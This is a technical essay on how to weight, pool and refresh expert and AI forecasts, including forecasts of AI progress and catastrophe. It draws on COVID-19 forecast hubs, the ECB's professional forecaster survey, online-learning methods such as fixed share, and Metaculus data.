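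The trained pool for deaths, by contrast, beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. A few teams were consistently good at forecasting deaths, and Ray and colleagues think this was because rising case numbers gave them warning. There was no equally reliable warning of a rise in cases, so the teams with the best recent scores had often just extended the current trend. Weights based on those scores were least reliable when the trend was about to turn. Weighting AI forecasters by their records could cause the same problem if they earned those records by extending trends.

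The European results are weaker evidence about shifts. About half the European models covered only a few countries, so a pool limited to the top ten teams had very few forecasts to combine in many places. The trained pools might have done better if they had included every team.

Equal weighting also had failures. The equally weighted mean was sometimes badly wrong because one team submitted an extreme forecast. In February 2021, for instance, Ohio's data temporarily showed a large spike in deaths, and some teams' forecasts were far off. The Hub had switched to the more robust median in July 2020. But at the start of each wave, no more than two models accurately predicted the rapid growth in cases, and an equally weighted median gave them almost no influence.

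Seasonal diseases such as influenza provide a steadier comparison because forecasters often have many years of data. Ray and colleagues report that even for these diseases, equal weights have often done about as well as trained ones. Trained weights are more likely to help when conditions are stable, but only if some forecasters are consistently more skilled than others.

### Economic forecasters and shared errors

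The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999. In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny and colleagues tested many ways of combining their answers, including weighting forecasters by past performance and dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging. Few methods beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. In the same survey, Budescu and Chen's contribution weights also helped more with inflation than with growth.

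When researchers try many methods, some will beat equal weighting by luck. Genre and colleagues adjusted for this and warned against assuming that the gains would last. Their warning was about weights, but different weights could have done little to fix the panel's largest later errors on inflation.

*A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues) reports that the forecasters tended to predict too little inflation in the survey's first decade and too much in its second. From 2020 to 2022, as the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed prices up, the forecasts were much too low. About 80% of the error in one-year-ahead inflation forecasts came from wrong assumptions about things like oil prices, exchange rates and wages. The forecasters disagreed relatively little about those assumptions, so giving some forecasters more weight would have left most of the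 error in place.

A shared error reduces the benefit of weighting, as the two-forecaster example shows. Suppose both forecasters are now too low by 2 on average. Any weights that add up to one leave the pool too low by 2 as well, which adds 2² = 4 to its squared error. The squared error is now 4.8 with the best weights and 5.25 with equal weights, so the advantage of the best weights falls from 36% to 9%.

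AI forecasters' shared underestimates of progress are a problem of this kind. One remedy is to add a forecast from a source that makes different mistakes, such as a rule that extends the current trend. Suppose the rule is unbiased but erratic, with an error variance of 9. On its own, its squared error is 9, compared with 5.25 for the equally weighted pair. But if its errors are independent of theirs, averaging its forecast with that of the pair halves the bias to 1 and gives a variance of (1.25 + 9)/4 = 2.56. The total squared error is then 3.56, about a third less than the pair's. The benefit disappears if the trend breaks in the direction that the forecasters expected.

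Another option is to correct the pooled forecast for its own recent errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* applied a simple version of this to the average forecast in a US survey of professional forecasters. Correcting for around half of the previous error often made the forecasts substantially more accurate, in data that included the financial crisis and the pandemic. For example, if a panel's last average was too low by 2, the correction would raise its next average by 1. This cuts the squared error caused by the bias from 4 to 1 if the bias persists, but introduces an error of 1 if the bias has gone.

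The European survey shows why such corrections should be partial and temporary. An organiser who learned in the first decade to raise the panel's inflation forecasts would have made them worse by doing so in the second. If the organiser had then learned to lower them, that correction would have made the forecasts worse in 2021.

### Moving weights part of the way towards equality

An organiser doesn't have to choose between full performance weights and equal ones. Shrinkage moves each performance weight part of the way towards equality:

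new weight = s × performance weight + (1 − s)/n

where n is the number of panel members and s is between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the performance weights don't change, and at s = 0 everyone has the same weight. If one expert on a panel of ten has all the weight, s = 0.5 gives that expert 55% and each of the others 5%.

In the two-forecaster example, moving the weights halfway to equality gives 0.65 and 0.35. The table shows the expected squared error for different chances of a swap:

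| Chance of a swap | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights of 0.65 and 0.35 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.52 | 1.27 | 1.25 |

The halfway weights keep three quarters of the gain if there is no swap and have less than half the loss if there is one. They beat equal weights when the chance of a swap is below 37.5%. At 25%, where full and equal weights tie, the halfway weights beat both. The best value of s in this example is 1 − 2p, where p is the chance of a swap, so equal weights are best only when that chance is 50%.

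Nobody knows p for a panel on AI risk, but a rough guess is probably good enough. In the table, the halfway weights do almost as well as the best weights if the true chance of a swap is between 10% and 40%.

The COVID-19 forecasts support a similar compromise. Ray and colleagues later tested limits on how much weight any one team could have. For cases, limits of 20% to 30% worked best, and much better than no limit, mostly because the pools did better near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a limit of 30% or higher made little difference. A limit of 10%, which gave all ten teams equal weight, was too strict for both. The Hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. But Ray and colleagues chose these limits after seeing the results, so the limits may work less well in another epidemic.

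Ruling out negative weights also makes the combined forecast less sensitive to a shift. In the two-forecaster example, suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then 133% for the better forecaster and −33% for the other, because the worse forecast helps to reveal the error in the better one. These weights give a squared error of 0.8, but it rises to 5.8 if the forecasters swap levels of accuracy. Without negative weights, it is best to use only the better forecaster, which gives a squared error of 1 before the swap and 4 after it. Equal weights give 2.05 in both cases.

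Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, applied this restriction to growth and inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. They found that they could estimate the best weights even with many forecasters, as long as the weights were positive and added up to one.

Zhao instead reduced the number of weights by sorting forecasters in a US survey of professional forecasters into five groups by past accuracy, taking a simple average within each group and weighting the five averages. Weighting the forecasters individually gave squared errors that were 9.1% higher on average than grouping them did. Like averaging the best few, grouping suits a panel whose past scores can't reliably rank individuals.

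### Reporting disagreement without pooling it

Sometimes an organiser can't defend any set of weights, including equal ones. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026, Center for Security and Emerging Technology) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 12.6% and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%, but neither group believes either number.

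Publishing the two estimates separately lets decision-makers check whether the disagreement affects their choice. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.05%, both groups' estimates support it and nobody needs to choose weights. If it is worth taking only above 5%, the decision depends on which group is right, and a pooled figure would hide that.

Lohn also proposes asking experts how much they don't know. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because you are certain of only one star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. If you assume that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

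For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). This can distinguish experts who arrive at the same probability for different reasons. An expert with C = 25% and N = 75% claims to know the odds well, while one with C = 0.1% and N = 0.3% also has a probability of 25% but admits to knowing almost nothing.

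The sceptics and the concerned group could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. If both had C = 0.05%, the sceptics would reach 0.1% with N = 49.95%, and the concerned group would reach 25% with N = 0.15%. They would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups these questions. Their stated arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for one.

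When ignorance is high, small changes in C or N can change the calculated probability a lot. If the expert with C = 0.1% and N = 0.3% raised C to 0.2%, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%, although the expert would still claim to know almost nothing. In such cases, belief and plausibility are more informative than the probability calculated from them.

Combining several experts' answers brings back the problem of choosing a rule. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe:

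| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the cases where experts contradict each other and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts contradictions as ignorance. Both rules treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, which is why the combined belief can be higher or lower than either expert's figure. AI experts who have read the same papers aren't independent, so these rules would count much of their evidence twice. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging.

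Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. An organiser can avoid it by publishing each group's answers without combining them. Lohn recommends still asking experts for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Outcomes can't test the answers to these two added questions the way they can test a set of probabilities, so the answers are more useful for explaining a group's estimate than for replacing it.

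## Can weights be made to follow a shift?

Weights can follow a shift if the organiser updates them after every resolved question and never lets anyone's weight get too close to zero. This works only when results arrive often and soon, so it suits forecasts of AI benchmarks much better than forecasts of catastrophe. No published elicitation of AI risk appears to have used such weights.

The methods come from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice. A panel answers a question and the organiser pools the answers. Once the outcome is known, the organiser adjusts the weights before the next question. The theory assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise, so its guarantees still hold if the world changes between questions.

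### Exponential weights

Everyone starts with the same weight. After each question, the organiser multiplies each expert's weight by

exp(−η × loss)

and then divides all the weights by their total, so that they add up to one. The loss is the expert's score on that question, where lower is better, and η is the learning rate. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which applies the method to economic forecasts, explains the two extremes. *From Many Models, One* notes that the weights never change at η = 0, while a very large η gives nearly everything to whoever has the lowest total loss.

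With the log score and η = 1, the rule simplifies because exp(−loss) is the probability the expert gave to what happened. If two experts start with equal weights and give the outcome probabilities of 80% and 20%, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

The pool's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert, whom the organiser can identify only afterwards. With these weights and the log score, the regret of a linear pool of n experts is never more than ln n, however many questions there are. The product of the probabilities that the pool gave to the actual outcomes equals the average of the experts' own products, so it is at least 1/n of the best expert's product. Taking minus the logarithm turns that factor of 1/n into an extra loss of at most ln n. For ten experts this is 2.3, or 0.023 per question over 100 questions.

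Other scores can have weaker guarantees. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) gives a limit of √(T ln n) for n experts over T questions, which applies to a large class of losses between 0 and 1, including absolute error. With ten experts and 100 questions, the limit is about 15, or 0.15 per question, which is larger than many real differences between experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that the usual guarantee for learning weights requires a score with an upper limit. That guarantee therefore doesn't cover an organiser who pools by the geometric mean of odds and uses the log score, which has no limit.

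Matching the best single expert is also a modest goal, because a good pool can beat all its members. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives a method for approaching the performance of the best fixed set of weights instead. After each question, the method moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have improved the pool's score. Over T questions, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only with √T, so the extra loss per question shrinks towards zero. But the best fixed weights are a poor target if the experts' ranking changes.

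### When the best expert changes

Suppose Expert A gives an 80% probability to what happens on each of ten questions, while Expert B gives it 20%. They then swap for the next ten. Under exponential weights with η = 1, each of the first ten questions multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by four, so it reaches 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Each question after the swap divides the ratio by four, so B needs ten questions to match A's weight. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because at η = 0.5 the ratio doubles with each question before the swap and halves with each one after, so B still needs ten.

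The guarantee holds throughout. Over the 20 questions, the pool and each expert have the same total log loss of 18.3, so the pool's regret is zero. But equal weights would have had a log loss of only 13.9, and following A for the first ten questions and then B would have had a log loss of 4.5.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, replaced the best single expert with a harder target, the best sequence of experts with k changes. Their fixed-share rule adds one step to exponential weights. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) analyse in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the organiser spreads a fraction α of the total weight evenly after each update:

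new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/n

This is the same formula as shrinkage towards equal weights, with s = 1 − α, but the organiser applies it after every question and carries the result forward. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that it gives plain exponential weights at α = 0 and equal weights at α = 1. For values of α between 0 and 1, no expert's weight can fall below α/n.

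With α = 0.1, A's weight levels off at about 93% during the first ten questions. The table shows what happens to B's weight after the swap:

| Questions since the swap | B's weight, exponential weights | B's weight, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.002% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% |

B is ahead after two questions because it starts from 7% instead of one in a million. Fixed share's total loss over the 20 questions is 8.5, less than half that of exponential weights and well below that of equal weights.

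The guarantee is also relative to the best sequence. With the log score and η = 1, fixed share's extra loss is at most

ln n + k ln(n/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term allows for the extra loss from finding the first good expert, the second for the extra loss from the k changes, and the third for the extra loss from sharing weight when nothing has changed. In the example, the terms add up to 0.7 + 3.0 + 1.9 = 5.6, and the actual extra loss is about 4.

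This limit is smallest when α is k/(T − 1), which is about 5% for one change in 20 questions. If the organiser tunes α well, the extra loss grows roughly as k ln n + k ln(T/k), as Herbster and Warmuth found. The extra loss depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so doubling the panel adds little.

Nobody knows in advance how many changes there will be. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) removes the need to know by setting α to 1/t at question t, which makes the guarantee only slightly weaker when changes are rare. But the weights respond more slowly later on. After 100 questions without a change, α is only 1%, and B would need four questions to overtake A instead of two.

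### The cost in calm periods

If A and B never swap, fixed share keeps giving B too much weight. The pool gives the outcome a probability of about 76% instead of A's 80%, which adds 0.05 to the loss on each question. Over 100 questions, fixed share's total loss is 5.6 higher than A's, compared with 0.7 higher for exponential weights.

Real experts also have bad luck, and a responsive rule can react to it as if it were a shift. Suppose A's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and B always says 20%. A is perfectly calibrated, but in a typical run of 40 questions, A will still miss two in a row once or twice. Each time, fixed share with α = 0.1 will put B ahead even though nothing has changed.

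A cleverer rule can't remove this trade-off. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, compare rules by their worst-case regret on every possible stretch of questions and prove that no rule can improve on all versions of fixed share. The organiser could instead start a new copy of exponential weights at every question and weight the copies by their results, so that copies started after the swap are unaffected by earlier results. The paper shows that the pool's forecasts would then be identical to those of fixed share with a suitable α.

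### Discounted scores and absent members

A simpler way to respond to a shift is to count old results for less. Chernov and Zhdanov analyse a running total in which

total loss = γ × previous total + new loss

where γ is between 0 and 1. This discounts an expert's score, which is different from discounting an old forecast. With γ = 0.9 and weights based on the discounted totals, the ratio of A's weight to B's reaches about 8,300 to one after ten questions, and B overtakes A five questions after the swap. After a much longer calm period it would take seven. A window that counts only the last six results would put B level after three questions and ahead after four.

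Discounting older scores, however, prevents the organiser from ever building up a long record. With γ = 0.9, an expert's average score is always at least as noisy as a plain average over 19 questions, even if the expert has answered 500. When forecasters have similar skill, estimated weights often need longer records than that to beat equal ones, so this discount would reduce the influence of older scores too quickly to be useful for them.

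The formal guarantee is weak for the same reason. With losses between 0 and 1, the pool's discounted loss is within √(ln n/(1 − γ)) of the best expert's. For ten experts and γ = 0.9, this bound is 4.8, nearly half the largest possible discounted loss of 10.

Chernov and Zhdanov also mention "mild restarts", where γ is 1 most of the time but much lower at critical moments. If the organiser set γ to 0.2 once, at the swap, A's lead would fall from 4¹⁰ to 4², and B would draw level after two questions. This method doesn't discount past results in calm periods, but the organiser has to recognise when a restart is needed. A major new AI model might justify one, or it might leave the ranking of experts unchanged.

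Panel members also skip rounds. Adding up their losses would reward absence, because someone who answers fewer questions has fewer losses. Absent members are known as sleeping experts in the theory. Adamskiy and colleagues describe the standard treatment, which is to leave an absent member's weight unchanged and redistribute the rest among those who answered. This is equivalent to assuming the absent member did exactly as well as the pool.

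Suppose three members have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first skips a question. The other two then make up 60% and 40% of the pool for that question. If they gave probabilities of 80% and 20% to the outcome that occurred, their weights become 0.43 and 0.07. These still add up to 0.5, so the first member's weight stays at 0.5. With the log score, the pool's total loss on the questions a given member answered is at most ln n more than that member's.

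The same method can handle specialists. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses it for weather forecasts, where an expert may specialise in certain events. A cybersecurity expert on an AI panel could likewise answer only questions about attacks. But each member then has a shorter record, so luck has more influence on the weights. A member who answers no questions during a shift also returns with a weight based on their record before it.

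### Testing for a change

An organiser can instead change the weights only when a test detects a shift. A simple test is a count that starts at zero, rises by one whenever B beats A, and falls by one whenever A beats B, but never goes below zero. When the count reaches a chosen level, the organiser resets the weights.

The table assumes that the better expert wins 80% of the questions and that the results are independent:

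| Count that triggers a reset | Average questions between false alarms | Average questions to detect a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 135 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |

Raising the level from 2 to 4 makes false alarms almost 19 times rarer and only about doubles the delay, so a cautious test is worthwhile when one expert is much better. When the experts are closer in skill, false alarms and delay both get worse. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) builds a more general test on fixed share, so the two approaches can also be combined.

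### When results arrive late

Everything so far assumes that each outcome arrives before the next question. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when it doesn't. If every outcome arrives τ questions late, the organiser can keep τ + 1 separate sets of weights and use them in rotation, so that each set has its last result before its next turn. If the guarantee without delay is f(T), the guarantee with delay is

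(τ + 1) × f(T/(τ + 1))

Each set of weights learns from only a small part of the record, and the losses from all that slow learning add up.

Suppose ten experts answer ten questions a quarter, and each question resolves two years later. Then 80 questions are unresolved at any time, so τ = 80. For losses between 0 and 1, the limit of √(T ln n) becomes √81 = 9 times as large. Over five years, or 200 questions, it rises from 21 to 193. The pool could never lose by more than 200 anyway, so the guarantee is almost useless.

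That is the worst case, in which outcomes can change in the most damaging way. Joulani and colleagues found that when outcomes follow a stable random pattern, delay only adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Delay therefore increases regret most when conditions are shifting, which is also when an organiser most needs the weights to adapt. In the example of A and B, if results arrived ten questions late, fixed share would need 12 questions instead of two to put B ahead.

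A question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 may have no result until 2050. *AAA* (2020), a paper on tracking objects in video, gives a limit that grows with √((T + D) ln n), where D is the total delay. If no results arrive until the last question, D is about T²/2 and the limit grows in proportion to T. The pool could then trail the best expert by the same amount on every question, however long the panel ran.

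Some methods can handle moderate delays in results. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) adapts both exponential weights and fixed share to late results. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) fills in missing results with guesses, for example that they will resemble recent ones, and tests this on weather forecasts made several weeks ahead. The pooled forecasts performed reliably from year to year. This is probably the closest working example to an expert panel on AI risk, because results were few and late. But the weather outcomes arrived within weeks, and guesses based on recent results are least reliable just after a shift.

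AI panels have had much longer delays. In the nearly three years after the XPT's forecasts closed, an average of only three or four of its questions resolved each quarter across all subjects, and few of those were about AI. A yearly survey would be little better, because its weights would change once a year, always based on the previous year's questions. LEAP surveys its panel monthly, but many of its questions are about 2027, 2030 or 2040.

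### How many questions a panel would need

The number of results needed depends on how much the experts disagree. The table assumes that the first expert's probability is correct, and shows roughly how many independent questions it takes, on average, for the evidence to favour that expert by 20 to 1:

| Correct expert | Other expert | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 16 |
| 70% | 50% | 36 |
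| 70% | 60% | 139 |

A panel would need about 18 resolved questions a quarter to detect a 20-point gap within half a year. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 70, which is unrealistic for busy experts. About 20 a quarter is therefore a sensible minimum, though it would reveal only large gaps.

Even 20 questions a quarter may be too few, because overlapping questions add less information, just as panel members who share errors do. If the experts' score differences on a quarter's questions are correlated at 0.1, 20 questions are worth only seven independent ones, and detecting the 20-point gap would take more than a year.

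One quarter's results can be too imprecise to show whether forecasters' relative performance has changed, as in Metaculus's contests between professionals and AI bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bots' score as −8.9 in the last quarter of 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.8 to 1, and −20.03 two quarters later, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The professionals' lead seems to have more than doubled, but the difference between the two quarters is not statistically significant. The contests did show that professionals were ahead in three of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

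An organiser can reduce the number of results needed by weighting a few groups instead of hundreds of individuals. With α = 0.1, fixed share's guarantee allows an extra loss of ln(339/0.1) = 8.1 each time the best of LEAP's 339 experts changes. The allowed loss per change falls to ln(4/0.1) = 3.7 if the organiser weights just four sources, such as a rule that extends the trend and the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and AI models.

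### Where adaptive weights could work now

Results arrive at very different rates for different kinds of AI question:

| Type of question | When results arrive | Main difficulty | Are adaptive weights workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Within months | Scores tend to rise together, and tests saturate | Yes |
| Revenue and other company figures | Often quarterly | A few companies share the same boom | Yes, but slowly |
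| AI incidents | Monthly or quarterly, if someone publishes a consistent count | Counts depend on who reports | Only as a trial |
| Catastrophes | Too late or never | No results to learn from | No |

Benchmarks are the best place to start. An organiser who asks forecasters to predict METR's time horizon at the end of a year, as LEAP did, could get results sooner by also asking for the probability that the horizon will pass four hours by the end of each quarter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP has also asked about technology companies' valuations and hiring, and about the construction of large data centres. Many of these figures come out regularly, so organisers could use them to cover subjects other than benchmarks.

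Incident counts need more care because a new reporting law could double the number of reported incidents without any change in the actual number. The weights would then shift towards experts who had followed the legislation. An organiser could score forecasts of incident counts for a year before letting them affect any weights.

AI forecasters are better suited to adaptive weights than people are, since they can answer hundreds of questions a month. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) used results from ForecastBench to learn weights for pairs of language models. In 11 of 16 comparisons, a pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model, and in all 16 the pair's Brier score was within 5% of that model's. Learning the weights mattered, but adding more models did not consistently help. This suggests that AI forecasters produce enough results to learn useful weights,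 but the study did not test whether the weights could adapt if a different model suddenly became the best.

Existing AI panels do much less. LEAP's weights do not reward accuracy, though Murphy and colleagues plan to identify the most accurate forecasters as questions resolve and to tell participants how well they have done. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in its community prediction, regardless of how accurate the forecasters have been.

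LEAP's one comparison based on past accuracy used members of the public. Murphy and colleagues split 832 people into a more accurate and a less accurate group, using their scores on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price on a given day. They then compared the groups on 68 forecasts about AI. The groups did not differ significantly on 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate group expected less progress on 28% and more on 22%. Weights based on those scores would therefore not have moved the public's forecasts consistently in either direction.

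Even if adaptive weights worked well for benchmarks, applying them to forecasts of catastrophe could do harm. Suppose A puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and B puts it at 10%. Using the weights that fixed share gives before the swap, the pooled estimate is 1.6%. Two benchmark results later it is 6%, although neither expert has changed their mind and nobody has learned anything about catastrophes. Since short-run accuracy in the XPT was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, an organiser should use these weights only for the kind of question that produced them.

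## When should an old judgment be discounted, renewed or dropped?

Adaptive weights change how much each expert counts, but they can't correct for an answer the expert no longer believes. An organiser holding an old answer can give it less weight, ask the expert again or drop it. Asking again is usually best, because the organiser then doesn't have to guess what the expert now thinks. Discounting by age is easier but less reliable. Dropping an answer makes sense once events have overturned the reasoning behind it.

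### How to tell that answers are stale

Forecasters should revise a forecast only when they learn something new. Since nobody can predict news, nobody should be able to predict a forecaster's next revision from the earlier ones. Nordhaus (1987) tests this in *Forecasting Efficiency* by collecting repeated forecasts of a single event, such as inflation in a particular year, and checking whether each revision is correlated with the one before.

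If a panel's median date for some AI milestone moves from 2060 to 2055, then to 2051, then to 2048, anyone watching would expect it to move earlier again, so the panel should already have chosen an earlier date. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of his 51 tests.

Analysts can apply the test to forecasts of AGI or catastrophe that won't resolve for decades, because it doesn't require outcomes. But it takes many revisions, because three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go up or down.

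Sound forecasts of a catastrophe can also fail the test. An expert who sees a steady 1% chance each year should give a 21.4% chance over the next 24 years and, after a year without the catastrophe, 20.6% over the remaining 23. Each further year without it lowers the forecast slightly. These small reductions are correct because the large upward revision that would balance them comes only if the catastrophe happens.

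Noise can also hide slow updating. If a few careless answers push a small crowd's forecast up one day, the forecast tends to fall back the next, which makes consecutive revisions negatively correlated. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found this pattern on questions with few predictions. On the largest questions, the correlation was positive but small, roughly 0.1 when estimated by eye.

A second test measures how much of a panel is out of date. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare a panel's average error with its latest average revision:

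outcome − new average = c + β × (new average − previous average) + noise

If a share λ of the panel fails to update in each round, and the rest take in all the news, β equals λ/(1 − λ). The table shows why, for news that should move everyone's forecast of an AI time horizon from 4 hours to 8:

| Share that didn't update | New average | Revision | Remaining error | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 0.33 |
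| 50% | 6 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 |
| 75% | 5 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 3 |

A coefficient of 1 therefore suggests that half the panel had not updated. Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to inflation forecasts from a quarterly survey of US professionals between 1969 and 2010. The result implied that forecasters updated about every six to seven months, so slightly more than half the panel was out of date in a typical quarter.

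The same coefficient would appear if everyone updated but moved only about halfway because they weren't sure how much to trust the news. Individual answers can distinguish the two cases. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, which looks more like people who haven't revisited the question. Asking such people again helps, but it does little for someone who has already reconsidered and is updating cautiously.

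If β were stable, an organiser could correct the pooled forecast by adding β times its latest revision. With β = 1, a forecast that had moved from 4 hours to 6 would be corrected to 8. However, *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* finds that the systematic errors change over time, and attributes the changes to unforeseeable structural shifts.

How stale expert judgments get also depends on conditions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters grew more attentive through the volatile 1970s and early 1980s and less attentive once the economy had calmed. Forecasters showed little sign of slow updating shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone noticed at once. Experts on an AI panel may likewise catch up on their own after a famous release, and fall furthest behind during months of steady progress that makes no headlines.

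Running these tests on AI timelines would take more data than any panel has published. The regression requires outcome data, so it works for benchmark scores but not for the arrival of AGI. For AGI, an analyst can estimate the same quantity with Nordhaus's test. If a share λ of the panel doesn't update in a given round, each revision should on average be λ times the previous one. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from zero takes about 16 pairs of consecutive revisions, and a correlation of 0.1 takes about 400.

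Three rounds of a question produce only one pair of consecutive revisions. Ten timeline questions, asked every quarter for two years, would produce 60. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) showed how to pool events that have few forecasts each, and *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper, used seven inflation events with about 23 monthly forecasts each. Pooling would help less for AI, since a single new model could move all ten forecast dates at once. The same people must also answer in every round, which rules out surveys that recruit new researchers each year.

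### Discounting answers by age

*The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) starts from the expectation that forecasts become more accurate as an event approaches and information accumulates. That is a good reason to discount old forecasts of next month's election. It matters much less for a question about 2050, because a forecast made six months ago had a horizon only about 2% longer than one made today. The case for discounting the older forecast depends on how much has happened since.

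The usual way to discount old judgments is to choose a half-life. With a half-life of three months, experts who last answered 0, 3, 6 and 12 months ago have weights in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.25 : 0.0625, or 55%, 28%, 14% and 3% of the total. If they put some risk at 10%, 6%, 4% and 2%, the pooled estimate is 7.8%, compared with 5.5% under equal weights.

The cost is a smaller panel. The effective number of forecasters is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 2.5 for these four people. The next table applies the same formula to a panel of 36, of whom three answer each month and nobody answers twice in a year:

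| Half-life | Average age of the answers, weighted | Effective forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 months | 9 |
| 3 months | 3.0 months | 23 |
| 6 months | 4.2 months | 31 |
| No discounting | 5.5 months | 36 |

Losing three quarters of the panel removes much less than three quarters of its information, because panel members share many of their errors. If those errors correlate at 0.3, the 36 people are equivalent to 3.1 independent forecasters and the effective nine to 2.6. A large panel can therefore use a short half-life when its field is moving fast, but a panel of nine that discounts heavily could end up depending on whoever answered last.

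Discounting by age alone has done poorly in the largest published comparison. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, pooled forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, which had an average of 893 forecasts each. They tried four sets of weights and took the median each time:

| Weights | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |
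| Based on the latest change in opinion | 0.137 |

Hassoun and colleagues cut a forecast's weight by 10% each time another forecast arrived. At that rate, the pool has an effective sample size of 19 forecasts, even when hundreds of people have answered. They report that the exact rate made little difference as long as the decay wasn't much faster.

The last method estimates when opinion changed. For every moment since the question opened, it calculates the probability that the forecasts before and after that moment came from different distributions. A forecast's weight is the probability that it was made after the latest change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, opinion seemed to shift in early August 2017. Two months later, forecasts made since the shift had weights of 0.8 to 1, and earlier ones had weights below 0.25. When opinion hasn't clearly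 changed, the weights stay close to those from plain exponential decay.

This method detects news only when forecasters react to it, so it can't help if they all miss it. It also followed the crowd on questions where the crowd moved the wrong way. A panel of 30 that answers twice a year would produce too few forecasts to show when opinion changed, but its organiser could apply the same principle by discounting answers based on what has happened since they were given.

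Metaculus's community prediction is a median weighted by recency. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 50 forecasts get about 96% of the weight, and the effective number of forecasters is about 34. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their dates, so if nobody revisited a question for a year, the community prediction would look just as current as before.

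Pooling can adjust for more than a forecast's age. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues gave less weight to older forecasts and more to forecasters with better records, then recalibrated the result by moving it away from 50%. They reported in 2017 that team forecasts pooled this way beat a prediction market, which had beaten a simple average.

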